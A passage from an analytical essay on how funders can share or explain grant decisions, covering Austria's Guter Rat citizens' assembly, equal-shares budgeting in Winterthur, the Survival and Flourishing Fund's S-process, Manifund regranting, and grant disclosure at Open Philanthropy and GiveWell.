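Pay and practical help can widen the pool. The Guter Rat paid members €1,200 a weekend, compared with €100 at the climate council, and covered travel, lodging, interpreters and childcare. In a survey before the first meeting, 43% of members said the money was one reason they came, and Haselmayer found it mattered more to unemployed people and those with little interest in politics. But the subject and the press coverage may also have encouraged people to reply. Registration was available only in German and English, which may partly explain why people born in Turkey or the former Yugoslavia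 registered at a third of the rate expected from their share of the population.

### The rules Engelhorn set

Engelhorn is a descendant of the founder of the chemical company BASF and inherited a fortune from her grandmother. Austria abolished its inheritance tax in 2008. She co-founded taxmenow, a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, and said that since the state would not tax her, she would have to redistribute the money herself.

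She paid the €25 million into a trust account before the project began. According to The Nation, her influence legally ended on 9 January 2024, the day she announced the council, so she had no veto over the grants. If the members could not agree by June, the money would return to her.

She did limit where the money could go. Haselmayer quotes the council's rules, which barred funding for anything "unconstitutional, anti-life or inhumane", for profit-making organisations, for political parties, and for the members or people connected to them. The Nation, writing before the council met, reported that religious groups, organisations that deny climate change and those that campaign against higher taxes were also barred. The council later funded Caritas, a Catholic charity, so any ban on religious groups did not cover church charities. The reported ban on opponents of higher taxes is more important,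 because the council could fund supporters of higher taxes and did.

Engelhorn set aside another €3 million for running the council, or 12 cents for each euro it gave away. About an eighth of the €3 million, €360,000, went to paying the members, and the rest had to cover costs such as the hotel, travel, interpreters and the project's staff.

### Six weekends in Salzburg

The council met on six weekends between 16 March and 9 June. The first two consisted mostly of talks by experts. *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer and Schindler 2024), an evaluation based on two surveys and ten interviews, describes a demonstration that several members remembered. The presenters showed Austrians' wealth as lengths of toilet paper, with a centimetre for people who owned little or nothing, about a whole roll for those with €800,000, and several travel bags full of rolls for billionaires.

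Members then chose a theme to work on and split into groups. They researched organisations, wrote ideas on pinboards, and discussed which projects to support and with how much. The Nation reported beforehand that all 50 members were meant to consent to the final division, with compromises to win over holdouts. Members said at the closing press conference that they had worked by consensus.

In at least one group, members used the size of a grant to settle a dispute. Two members badly wanted to fund a particular project, and the others doubted or opposed it. The moderator let everyone talk about why the dispute upset them before returning to the facts. The group finally agreed to give the project a much smaller sum, so it got money mainly because two people refused to give way.

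One member said the tone became rougher as they came closer to dividing the money. She noticed people offering to trade support for each other's proposals. Two other members gave opposite accounts of the same group. One thought its research was thorough and its members agreed with one another. The other said a dominant man proposed organisations that had little to do with the theme, and his tired colleagues approved them because they were glad to have something on the flipchart.

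Most members were much happier than these accounts suggest. Of the 39 who answered the final survey, 37 thought the council was a good thing, and nearly all thought the moderation was fair, though about a fifth said that some members had too much influence. The 11 members who did not answer may have been less satisfied. Of the nine who had answered the first survey but not the last, seven were men, and 89% said they were interested in politics, compared with 53% of the others. The council also commissioned the evaluation from the institute that had selected its members, so the institute was partly assessing its own work.

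### Where the money went

On 18 June the council announced grants to 77 organisations, averaging about €325,000. The grants ranged from €40,000 to €1.6 million, according to Courthouse News' *Austrian heiress' 25 million euro giveaway finalized*, an Agence France-Presse report. The largest, about 6% of the total, went to the conservation group Naturschutzbund Österreich. Organisations will often receive their money over several years so that they can plan, according to DW's *Austria* (2024).

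Besides Caritas, the recipients included the Protestant charity Diakonie, women's shelters, fire departments and newspapers run by homeless people (ABC News, *Young heiress distributes millions to organizations that help improve Austrian society*). The council also funded groups that campaign or do research on inequality, including Attac Austria, the Momentum Institute, the Tax Justice Network and the World Inequality Lab (CBS News, *She asked 50 strangers*).

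Members said they had considered how serious each organisation was and whether the money would have a lasting effect. After two weekends of talks, they had eight days to choose 77 recipients, working in parallel groups. A professional funder might spend weeks checking a single large grant. The council could manage this pace partly because many of its recipients were well-known charities with long records, unlike a new research group in a technical field.

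### What the press made of it

The Guter Rat also aimed to start a public debate about wealth. *Über Reichtum berichten* (Theine, Verita and Gartiser, 2025), a study for the German trade union IG Metall's Otto Brenner Foundation, examined how well it succeeded. The study classified and compared the arguments in the council's press releases, website and 137 social media posts and in 162 items in 26 German-language media from January to October 2024.

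The council argued most often that redistribution should be democratic. This argument made up about 40% of the council's positions but only 26% of those in the media. Criticism of the economic system made up 17.5% of the council's positions and 13% of those in the media. Many of the articles were about Engelhorn herself. Around a quarter of the items challenged the council's case, either by criticising its aims or methods (17%) or by defending the existing system (6%). Some cited socially minded entrepreneurs as a counterexample. These positions were slightly more common in conservative and right-wing outlets.

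The researchers conclude that the media paid too little attention to structural inequality. That judgment depends on how much attention they think the subject deserves. Whether or not one shares it, their counts suggest that a donor can give up control of the money and still be the main subject of the coverage. A foundation that hopes an assembly will make its giving look less personal might be disappointed, at least the first time.

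### Why the grants leaned one way

Few of Engelhorn's critics would be surprised that a council for redistribution funded campaigners against inequality. The council also funded many mainstream charities, but it is fair to ask whether its choices reflected the views of the Austrian public or those of the donor. The members, the briefings and the framing of the task could each have pushed it toward the donor's views.

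The members matched the public on the one political question the organisers asked, which was whether wealth is fairly distributed. About three-quarters of Austrians think it is not, so the organisers aimed to fill 38 of the 50 seats with people who agreed. They set no quotas for party or for views on tax. The match did not last until the first meeting. Among the 36 members who answered the question every time, about nine thought the distribution was fair when they registered in January. By March, before any expert had spoken, only about three still thought so, and by June only one did.

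Haselmayer and Schindler suggest that the early shift may have happened because press coverage changed people's minds, because members gave the answer they thought the council wanted, or because some had disguised their views in January to improve their chances of selection. They consider the last explanation unlikely because applicants would have had to know how the quotas worked. A quota for opinions can guarantee balance only in the answers people give when they apply.

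The members' views continued to change during the six weekends.

| Members who... | Before the first weekend | After the last | Number who answered both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the richest 1%'s share of wealth at 40–49% | 26% | 47% | 34 |
| wanted the richest 1% to own much less | 68% | 90% | 31 |
| wanted much higher taxes on wealth | 50% | 63% | 39 |
| favoured a wealth tax starting at €1 million | 51% | 86% | 35 |
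| were active in a party, association or NGO | 8% | 32% | 37 |

The briefings probably had some effect. The experts had discussed the share of wealth owned by the richest 1%, which the researchers put at 40% to 50%. More members chose the right range afterwards, although over half still got it wrong. Members' opinions changed more than their knowledge did, so the facts they learned can't fully explain the shift. Neither the organisers nor the experts could explain the rise in support for a €1 million threshold. Members may have persuaded one another.

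Almost all the council's members supported some kind of wealth tax before the first talk, so the experts had few opponents to convert. The framing was probably more important. The donor was a well-known campaigner for taxing the rich, members could tell from the council's name what the money was for, and their task was to address the unequal distribution of wealth. A group that started out evenly divided on tax might still have funded women's shelters and campaigners against inequality. Without a second council working from a different question, nobody can separate the effects of the experts, the members' earlier views and the framing, and the evidence doesn't justify treating the grants as a measure of what Austrians would do with €25 million.

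### What deliberation does to opinions elsewhere

Surveys of other assemblies also find that members learn about the subject and change some of their views. However, Haselmayer and Schindler note that in research on inequality, giving people facts tends to change how they judge it, but has less consistent effects on which policies they support.

The most convincing studies compare participants with similar people who stayed at home. For America in One Room in 2019, researchers at Stanford University brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend, and surveyed both them and a separate group that did not attend with the same questions. The participants' views on disputed policies moved closer together across party lines, and the comparison group makes it less likely that news events caused the change. The Guter Rat's evaluation had no comparison group, and its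 percentages are based on 31 to 39 people, so a change of ten points can mean three or four members.

Neither design shows whether people's new opinions are better than their old ones. About 15% of the Guter Rat's members said the discussions had changed their minds, and another 46% said this was partly true. They may have listened to good arguments or given in to confident speakers. An evaluator can test whether members learned facts, but no similar test shows whether a nature reserve deserved more money than a shelter.

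### How organisers steer an assembly

Organisers have the most influence when they write the question. A council asked how to reduce inequality will answer differently from one asked how to make Austria more prosperous, even if the members are the same. Engelhorn left the process after helping to choose the topics. Her project manager, Alexandra Wang, also made sure that climate featured heavily, arguing that people with yachts and jets emit more carbon. The largest grant then went to a conservation group. Members may have chosen it for other reasons, but outsiders cannot tell. Two safeguards are to publish the question early so that people with opposing views can comment on it, and to let members revise it at their first meeting.

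Whoever chooses the speakers decides which arguments members hear. Engelhorn did not pick the experts herself, and the team planned to put their presentations online, which would let outsiders look for missing views. About 90% of the members surveyed thought the talks were balanced, yet around 40% would at least partly have liked to hear other experts. Members rated the balance after the talks, so those the experts had persuaded may have been less likely to notice a gap. Haselmayer and Schindler suggest involving members in choosing speakers, if there is enough time. Some organisers have people from rival camps check the briefing materials, which doesn't rely on members to notice missing arguments.

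Speakers would probably have even more influence in an assembly on catastrophic AI risk. Most Austrians already had an opinion about wealth, but many people would have little to weigh against an expert's confident estimate of AI risk, and experts disagree widely.

Moderators can steer a discussion by deciding who speaks next, how long a dispute continues and what goes on the flipchart. About one in ten of the Guter Rat's members thought the moderators had at least partly tried to influence discussions with their own opinions. But another member wanted them to intervene more, to stop the most talkative people from dominating. Moderators who hold back to avoid bias can let the loudest members take over, so the same firm rules on speaking time for everyone can help. An observer who reports to the public could also check the moderators' conduct.

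The deadline, and what happens if members miss it, affect how hard they can bargain. At the Guter Rat, the €25 million would have gone back to Engelhorn if members had failed to agree. This gave everyone a reason to compromise, but it also gave a stubborn minority more power, because the others stood to lose the whole sum. A majority vote as a last resort would reduce that power, but it would also make it easier to ignore a minority with a serious objection.

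A funder could test its own influence by convening two assemblies from the same pool of volunteers, with different speakers and moderators. The Guter Rat had enough registrations to fill several assemblies with the same quotas. If the two made similar choices, the funder could be more confident that the speakers and moderators hadn't determined the result, and if they didn't, it would learn how much its arrangements mattered. At Engelhorn's prices, a second assembly would cost up to €3 million, which would be hard to justify for a €25 million fund but much easier for a funder that spends hundreds of millions a year.

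## Rules that turn many judgments into a budget

The Guter Rat divided Engelhorn's money by consensus. When a group votes instead, the counting rule can decide whether a minority gets anything. Foundations that rely on expert evaluators need a rule too, because experts disagree.

### A minority's project under two rules

Suppose 100 people have 100 units of money to spend. Five local projects, such as a playground and a youth club, cost 20 units each, and 80 people approve all five. A project to reduce a catastrophic risk also costs 20 units, and the other 20 people approve only that project.

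Most participatory budgets rank projects by votes and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Each local project has 80 approvals and the risk project has 20, so the five local projects take the whole budget. The fifth of the group who wanted the risk project get nothing.

Researchers who study voting rules designed the method of equal shares to prevent this, and cities in Poland and Switzerland have used it. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, set out how it works. With simple approvals, the steps are:

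1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. In the example each person gets one unit, which can go only to projects that person approves.
2. Split the cost of each project equally among its supporters. Anyone with too little left pays what remains, and the others cover the difference.
3. Among the projects whose supporters can pay in full, fund the one that costs each supporter least.
4. Deduct the payments and repeat until no remaining project has supporters who can afford it.

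If voters give points instead of approvals, supporters pay in proportion to their points. For each project, the method finds the price per point, *q*, at which the payments add up to the cost:

cost = sum over all supporters of the smaller of (*q* × points given) and (money left)

It then funds the project with the lowest *q*.

In the example, each local project costs its 80 supporters a quarter of a unit each, so after four projects they can't buy the fifth. The risk project costs its 20 supporters one unit each, which is all they have. The majority therefore gets four projects instead of five, and the minority gets the risk project.

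Now suppose the risk project costs 40. Its supporters have only 20 units between them, so they can't pay for it.

| | Funding by most approvals | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Risk project costs 20 | Five local projects | Four local projects and the risk project |
| Risk project costs 40 | Five local projects | Four local projects, with 20 units unspent |

The organisers must then decide what to do with the unspent money. If they give it to the most popular unfunded project, they fund the fifth local project, and the result is the same as if they had counted approvals.

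A group can pay for a project by itself only if its share of the voters is at least as large as the project's share of the budget. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution would need support from 16% of the voters if the budget were $1 billion, and from 80% if it were $200 million.

*Participatory Funding Coordination* (Aziz and Ganguly, 2021) formally defines this kind of protection for donors who pool their own money. A result is proportional if, whenever a group approves only projects that its members' combined budgets can cover, all of those projects get funded. The risk supporters meet that condition when their project costs 20 but not when it costs 40, so a proportional result can still leave them with nothing. Another test in the paper requires that each person's money go only to projects that person approves. Funding by most approvals fails this test because the risk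 supporters' share helps pay for local projects they did not approve.

### Combining votes with discussion in Winterthur

The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, gives about CHF 380,000 of a foundation's money to local cultural projects each year. For 2025 the organisers invited 250 residents drawn by lot. Of these, 42 agreed to take part and 38 stayed. The organisers set no quotas, and over 60% of the members had higher education.

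The year before, the committee had used equal shares to allocate half the budget based on online votes, then divided the rest in discussion. The most popular projects won money in the online vote, so members never discussed them. Some members were also unsure whether to vote for what they liked or for what the city needed. Yang and Scheurer therefore designed a process with separate votes for each.

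The members first agreed on eight "impact fields", such as curiosity and learning, support for newcomers, and nature. They weighted the fields by giving them points. Curiosity and learning received 19% of the points, and tradition and history 6%. Members also voted on how much of the budget to allocate through group discussion and how much through individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80% for group discussion but averaged almost exactly half, so the organisers split the money evenly.

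The calculation treated each field as an extra voter with its own share of the money. Based on these weights, the share was about CHF 36,000 for curiosity and learning and about CHF 11,000 for tradition and history. Each member also had a share of roughly CHF 5,000.

Each member rated about 30 of the 121 proposals at home. Thirty-six members met on 1 March 2025. In the morning, small groups discussed projects in particular fields and gave points to those projects. In the afternoon, each member saw the groups' results and divided 20 points among at least three projects. Software then funded projects whose supporters, both people and fields, could together cover the cost. It picked the affordable project with the strongest support, whereas the standard method picks the one with the lowest price. Members could look up "voting receipts" showing how much each person and field had paid towards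 each project.

Yang and Scheurer compared the result with what would have happened if the committee had counted only one kind of vote and funded projects in order of popularity.

| Votes counted | Rule | Projects | Average grant (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | Most points first | 35 | 10,855 |
| Group votes | Most points first | 33 | 11,476 |
| Both | Equal shares | 43 | 8,812 |

Equal shares funded more projects, and smaller ones. It also scored higher on how well the grants matched the eight fields, with 86.0 against 71.0 and 68.5. This was mainly because of the number of projects, since each portfolio scored about two points per project.

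The comparison also changes both the rule and the votes. Yang and Scheurer did not rank projects by both kinds of votes combined, or apply equal shares to the individual votes alone. Equal shares probably contributed to the extra projects, because it makes supporters of an expensive project use up more of their money, but we can't tell from the study how much. Yang and Scheurer also did not test whether members with unusual tastes did better, which is the main attraction of equal shares for supporters of an unpopular cause. Yang helped to design the process, and Scheurer works for the foundation that paid for it.

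### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method for a few expert evaluators and a donor who has to decide how far to trust each of them. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it. They call it the S-process, where S stands for "simulation". A round works as follows:

1. An applicant normally needs a "speculation grant", a quick grant from someone whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one.
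2. The funders agree on a group of evaluators, usually six for a single track.
3. For each application they evaluate, the evaluators draw a value curve, which shows how much good they think each further dollar would do.
4. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more money.
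6. Software simulates how the money would flow through the evaluators to the applicants, so everyone can see what would happen if a curve changed.
7. The funder makes any last adjustments. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* notes that "Funders always have final say".

In an earlier round, the software had the evaluators take turns, each placing $1,000 wherever they valued it most. Taking turns matters because each evaluator's best allocation depends on what the others fund. For example, an evaluator with $1 million might value the first dollar for laboratory X at 10 and the first for laboratory Y at 5, with the value of further dollars falling linearly to zero once a laboratory has $1 million. Alone, she would give X about $667,000 and Y about $333,000, at which point another dollar would be worth 3.3 in either place. But if a second evaluator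 is putting his own $1 million into Y, further funding for Y becomes less valuable to her, and she gives all of her money to X.

An applicant therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says this is deliberate and that the recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion. SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio although at least two evaluators publicly objected. However, SFF also gives some of the money to a simulated evaluator that holds the average of everyone's views.

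The S-process resembles equal shares in that a minority can fund a project that others dislike. But the evaluators' shares are not equal, because the funder decides how much to trust each evaluator. SFF's three tracks show how much this can matter. Six evaluators served on the Main Track, three on the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to empower disadvantaged people, and three on the Freedom Track, which aims to prevent concentrations of authority. The 2024 column comes from *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024).

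| Source of recommendation | 2024 ($m) | Expected for 2025 ($m) | 2025 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Fairness Track | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Freedom Track | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Simulated average evaluator | 1.69 | – | 3.58 |

The Freedom and Fairness Tracks had the same number of evaluators and the same expected budget in 2025, but the Freedom evaluators directed almost eight times as much money. The difference could reflect Tallinn's trust in them, their own enthusiasm for applicants, or both.

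The tracks also chose different grantees. In 2025 the Freedom evaluators recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI risk group, compared with $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. A Cornell University laboratory working on responsible AI got $170,000, all from Fairness evaluators.

Habryka has since opened a version of the method to other donors. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform with a funding round every three months. Funders say which projects and evaluators they would support first, and at what point another would be just as good a use of the money. Those who want to fund the same project share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million wants a project to get up to $100,000, and one with $1 million wants it to get up to $150,000. The first funder pays $75,000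 of the first $100,000, and the second pays the other $25,000 plus all of the next $50,000. No funder can block another's grant, so each can back a minority cause, though richer funders can give it more.

### Regranting

Regranting needs no counting rule because no regrantor needs the others' agreement. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023, with a total regranting budget of $5.2 million to date. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each. If Manifund could raise $5 million for 2026, it planned to start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and another 20 with $50,000 each. Those who made good grants could get more.

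Manifund argues that part-time regrantors notice projects that professional staff would miss, because they have different contacts and expertise. It thinks many people's first $100,000 of grants would do more good than a professional's last $100,000. It also says a programme can add regrantors more easily than a foundation can hire and train staff.

Its best example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group. In August 2023 four regrantors gave it $143,000, its first funding. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats the early grant like an investor's stake and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund has regranted so far. Much smaller grants also seem to have helped people at the right moment. A regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time to study AI consciousness, and a year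 later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

The Timaeus calculation measures whether a later funder liked the same group, not whether the group reduced any risk. Coefficient Giving works in the same small field as Manifund, so it isn't an independent judge. Some grantees might have succeeded without Manifund's money. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, had already raised $2 million from larger funders before it got $335,000 from Manifund's regrantors. Manifund was trying to raise money when it published these cases, and it picked most of them after asking an AI model to rank its past grants. Together, the cases account for about $740,000, or a seventh of the total.

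SFF's speculation grants are a form of regranting too. At one point about 20 volunteers had a combined budget of roughly $10 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. Lightcone Commons has a similar system. Someone with a budget can give a project $10,000 immediately. If evaluators then fund the same project in the next round, the first $10,000 of the new grant refills that person's budget. This rewards people for predicting what the evaluators will like, so a regrantor with unusual priorities could run out of money.

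### Giving some seats to the public

Equal shares works with any group of voters, including residents drawn by lot. The S-process and regranting have so far spread power among specialists, or at least among people whom donors and administrators trust to judge the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has widened the range of these people's interests, saying it would choose evaluators with relevant expertise for its 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It also asked readers of the forum LessWrong to suggest candidates, but the organisers still make the choice.

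Suppose SFF gave two of its six Main Track seats to members of the public. If all six evaluators had equal budgets, those two could direct a third of the money without persuading any of the specialists. If the funder set the budgets, the two public members might direct almost nothing. He could also adjust the grants afterwards. A seat therefore gives the public real power only if it comes with a guaranteed sum.

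*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about 86% of the recommended money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. With such a guarantee, public evaluators who cared more about other causes could fund them even if every specialist thought the money would do more good elsewhere. But the software lets each evaluator fill gaps that the others leave, so the specialists could put more of their own money into a risk project that the public evaluators had ignored. The total might then change less than the public evaluators' choices would suggest.

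Public evaluators would also need time. *Lightcone Commons* suggests about 50 hours for a funder who wants to choose projects directly, but about 10 for one who follows the evaluators' debates and decides whom to trust. Members of the public could do the second job, deciding whose priorities and reasoning deserved more money while specialists judged the projects. They might still favour the most persuasive evaluator over the most accurate one, just as assembly members might favour the most persuasive speaker.

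### Where the rules break

Equal shares can reward people who hide their support for popular projects. Suppose 20 of the 80 local supporters in the first example also want a library that costs 20. If they vote honestly, the four local projects use up their money and the library fails. If they approve only the library, they can buy it, and the other 60 can still pay for three local projects. The 20 trade one local project for a library they may want more, while the other 60 just lose a project. If too many people try this, popular projects can fail.

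Something similar may have happened in Winterthur. One member ignored every project that had received very high group votes, and another ignored those that seemed to have no chance. Members were more likely to support projects with broad backing from other groups, but less likely if the backing was higher than the project's online ratings predicted. Yang and Scheurer think members held back when a project looked safe, but the two measures are closely related, so other explanations are possible. Where independent judgment matters, they suggest hiding the group results until after the individual vote. That would make it harder to vote this way, but voters could still guess which projects were popular.

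An S-process evaluator could likewise understate the value of a project, hoping that someone else would fund it. On Lightcone Commons, every funder can respond when another changes their plan, and no round ends until all of them approve. If the funders keep revising their plans in response to each other without reaching agreement, Habryka can remove a funder.

Large projects that can't start with partial funding are hard to fund with any of these methods. In Winterthur, the most expensive allowed project cost CHF 40,000, more than even the richest field could pay alone. The S-process can combine several evaluators' money, but the curves in its earlier rounds could only fall as funding rose. A laboratory that needs $5 million before it can do anything useful doesn't fit such a curve, because its first $4 million achieves nothing and its last $1 million achieves a great deal. Regrantors with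 $50,000 budgets can pay for the first months of a project, but someone else must pay for the rest.

Projects that few people understand do worst under a public vote. If 5% of voters see the value of a technical safety project, equal shares gives them 5% of the budget, while a count of approvals will probably give the project nothing. In Winterthur, members didn't have time to read enough about even the cultural proposals, and they spent much of the workshop catching up. One member also reported that others "didn't understand that smaller projects require fewer points than larger ones". Yet 30 of the 32 who answered the survey were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part. People can trust a calculation without being able to check it, so the receipts are less useful for accountability than they look. Under the S-process and regranting, one informed enthusiast can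 get a project funded, even if that person is wrong and better-informed colleagues object.

Conflicts of interest also become more serious when a few people can fund a project by themselves. Under equal shares, an applicant's 20 friends could pool their shares to fund a project that might not have won under a count of approvals. SFF's evaluators declare their conflicts and can't fund applicants they have ties to, but other evaluators can, and many people in this field know one another. Three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't check their connections. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators normally earn 2% of the money that follows their advice. An evaluator whose recommendations moved $5 million would earn $100,000, which gives them a reason to recommend spending money instead of saving it.

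Regranting has the fewest checks because no second evaluator has to approve a grant, and the contacts that help regrantors find good projects can also make them partial. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI laboratories. A laboratory employee who funds a group that tests their employer's models has an obvious conflict of interest. Manifund publishes its regrants, so outsiders can look for such ties after the money has gone out.

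## Publishing the reasons for grants

Manifund's list of regrants shows who received money and who chose them. To judge whether a grant was a good idea, outsiders also need to know why the funder made it. A funder that publishes its reasons keeps full control of its money, so it gives up less than it would with a panel or an assembly. Publishing reasons still takes staff time and carries some risks, and over the past decade the largest AI risk funder has published less and less about each grant.

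### Four levels of disclosure

Funders disclose anything from a bare list to a detailed argument.

| Level | What the funder discloses | What an outsider can check or contest |
|---|---|---|
| List of grants | Recipient, amount, date and broad area | Total spending, how few recipients share it, and ties between funder and recipient |
| Short summary | A sentence or paragraph on what the money is for | Whether the work fits the funder's stated aims, and whether the recipient did it |
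| Full rationale | Criteria, evidence, expected results and doubts | Factual errors, weak assumptions, and predictions that later fail |
| Reasons for refusal | Why an application failed, usually told only to the applicant | The applicant can correct mistakes; others can look for bias only if the funder publishes its refusals too |

The hypothetical $2 million grant discussed earlier would pay for a test of whether an AI model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. If the funder published only a list of grants, the laboratory's neighbours would learn only that the laboratory had received money for biosecurity. If the funder published a summary, they would learn about the experiment and could object to it. They would need the full rationale to find out whether the funder's staff had considered the risk of an accident, and how likely they thought one was.

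Refusals are easy to overlook because a list of grants doesn't show them. If a funder supports 30 research groups and three campaigning groups, outsiders can't tell whether it dislikes campaigners or only three applied. Rejected applicants are also among the people best able to spot a funder's mistake, since they know their own work and have a strong motive to check.

### How Open Philanthropy came to publish less

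Coefficient Giving began inside GiveWell, and for its first few years it shared GiveWell's habit of explaining almost everything. In *Challenges of Transparency*, Holden Karnofsky (2014), who co-founded the organisation and later ran it as Open Philanthropy, described how much work this took. A colleague who had not helped write a page usually checked its claims before publication. Grantees could comment on drafts, and some negotiations over wording lasted months. Staff were also reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee very uncomfortable. Readers therefore saw the funder's doubts in a form the grantee could accept.

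At the time, Karnofsky thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Writing for the public improved the staff's thinking, and grantees corrected important errors. Readers could check a claim that looked wrong by following its footnotes to the evidence. He doubted that any reader checked most of the claims, but because anyone could, the unchecked ones were somewhat more credible.

Two years later, in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky 2016), he explained that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. It would still do so for grants that illustrated its thinking, and would normally list the others with their date, amount, recipient and focus area. It would also keep publishing its strategies, annual reviews and major changes of mind. Staff began to avoid the word "transparency" because it suggested they would disclose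 nearly everything.

Most grants still got a web page with a brief summary. As of July 2025, Open Philanthropy's communications team drafted the summary, the grant's investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested changes. The summaries ended in mid-2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds now has a database of the "vast majority" of its grants, and new entries usually appear within a few months.

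A list of the vast majority of grants may still leave out a lot of the money, as the missing grant to Resolution shows. The entry may be late, but until it appears, the list's total will be much too low.

### Whether the 2016 reasons hold up

The first reason was time. Karnofsky spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts explaining why AI risk was an outstanding cause for philanthropists, and many other people worked on them. He still thought the posts gave only a broad outline of the argument.

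But those posts justified a whole cause, which a funder needs to do only occasionally. In the rationale for a single grant, staff can link to the general case and explain why they chose this group and this amount, and what could go wrong. Spending ten hours on each of the 100 largest grants would take about 1,000 hours a year, or half of one person's working time. An organisation that expects to spend about $1 billion on AI in a year can afford that.

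Writing public explanations would take some time from grant investigators, who are in short supply. Investigators at Open Philanthropy used to write one document for both colleagues and the public. The organisation later assigned the public version to other staff, and Karnofsky said this made it more efficient overall, although each public write-up took more work. Staff approve some grants in under two weeks, so it is reasonable not to delay the money for an explanation, which they could publish afterward.

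The second reason was that a general audience sent few helpful replies. Karnofsky accepted some responsibility for this, because Open Philanthropy could not lay out its full case for those readers. It got most of its useful criticism from specialists. In AI safety, however, many specialists work for groups that Coefficient Giving funds or might fund, so they may be more reluctant to offend it than outsiders, who know less but have less to lose. One participant in an online discussion of its AI grants guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could reduce a group's chances of getting money.

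A funder that publishes its reasons only to improve its own decisions can sensibly stop if the replies aren't useful. But if it publishes them because its choices affect other people, those people have a claim to an explanation even if they have nothing to teach the staff.

The third reason, that opponents could learn grantees' plans, is the most convincing. A group that lobbies for an AI law does not want companies that oppose the law to know which legislators it is trying to win over or what compromise it would accept. Even the recipient and amount of a grant can reveal a funder's tactics. But this risk mostly applies to political work, and it fades once a bill has passed or failed. The risk is a poor reason to withhold the rationale for funding a study of how AI models deceive their users, since there is no campaign for an opponent to disrupt.

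Harassment, the fourth reason, can do people lasting harm that a funder can't undo. Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees lived in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects, and it is right to leave such grants off a public list. In other cases, Open Philanthropy withheld less. From 2023 it removed the names of most individual grantees but still published the amount and focus area. A funder can also publish its reasons without identifying the grantee, unless the project is so distinctive that readers would guess who it is.

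Finally, Karnofsky worried that people would misread what Open Philanthropy published. Some might see it as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as obsessed with technology and overconfident. Either impression could put off potential staff, grantees and partners.

Saying little doesn't prevent misreading, though. When Open Philanthropy funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue, people argued fiercely about the decision before the funder had published even a one-paragraph summary. In late 2024 an official on its AI governance team wrote a public post to correct what they called growing misconceptions about what the team funded and why. In the discussion of the post, the official confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The boundaries were fuzzy, and the team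 looked for other donors for such work. Anyone planning a conservative AI policy group would have wanted to know this early, and could not have learned it from a list of past grants.

### Why GiveWell explains more

GiveWell has kept most of the transparency practices its former offshoot gave up. In *Our Approach to Transparency* (GiveWell, 2024), it says it expects to publish a page for every grant it recommends. Since 2023 these pages have included summaries of the key assumptions, the estimated cost-effectiveness and the largest sources of uncertainty. It also publishes short notes on programmes it dropped after a first look, which is rare among funders, and keeps the old versions of reviews it has substantially revised. Grantees can respond to the reasoning behind a grant. In 2022 GiveWell ran the Change Our Mind contest, inviting outsiders to find flaws in its cost-effectiveness analyses.

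GiveWell exists mainly to recommend charities to the public, and donors have little reason to follow its advice if they can't see the basis for it. It therefore looks for grants that it can justify with public, verifiable information. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy dropped this requirement so that it could consider riskier ideas with higher possible returns. Trials of malaria nets have counted deaths, but nobody has a comparable count for research meant to prevent a future catastrophe.

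The reasons for an AI grant may be less certain than those for other grants, but a funder can still publish them. GiveWell's early pages often used phrases like "we would guess that" to separate guesses from evidence. Karnofsky recalled another funder that would not publish its reasoning because the reasoning fell short of academic standards. If every funder took that view, the most speculative grants would get the least scrutiny.

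The more important difference is whom each organisation has to persuade. GiveWell needs thousands of donors to keep giving. Open Philanthropy mainly needed to satisfy Cari Tuna and Moskovitz, who can ask its staff for any document. The couple now fund grants under both kinds of disclosure, in roughly equal amounts for 2026. GiveWell expects to publish its reasoning on the grants it recommends, while most of Coefficient Giving's AI grants will get a one-line database entry.

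### Two funders of AI safety research

Some funders have published reasons for AI grants in far more detail than Coefficient Giving does now. The Long-Term Future Fund, since renamed the Transformative AI Fund, used to explain its choices in regular payout reports. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) covered $923,150 in grants, each written up by the fund manager most enthusiastic about it. One manager, Helen Toner, wrote up a $17,900 grant to Alex Lintz for a two-day workshop on careers in AI governance, and agreed with the organisers that the field was immature and hard to enter.

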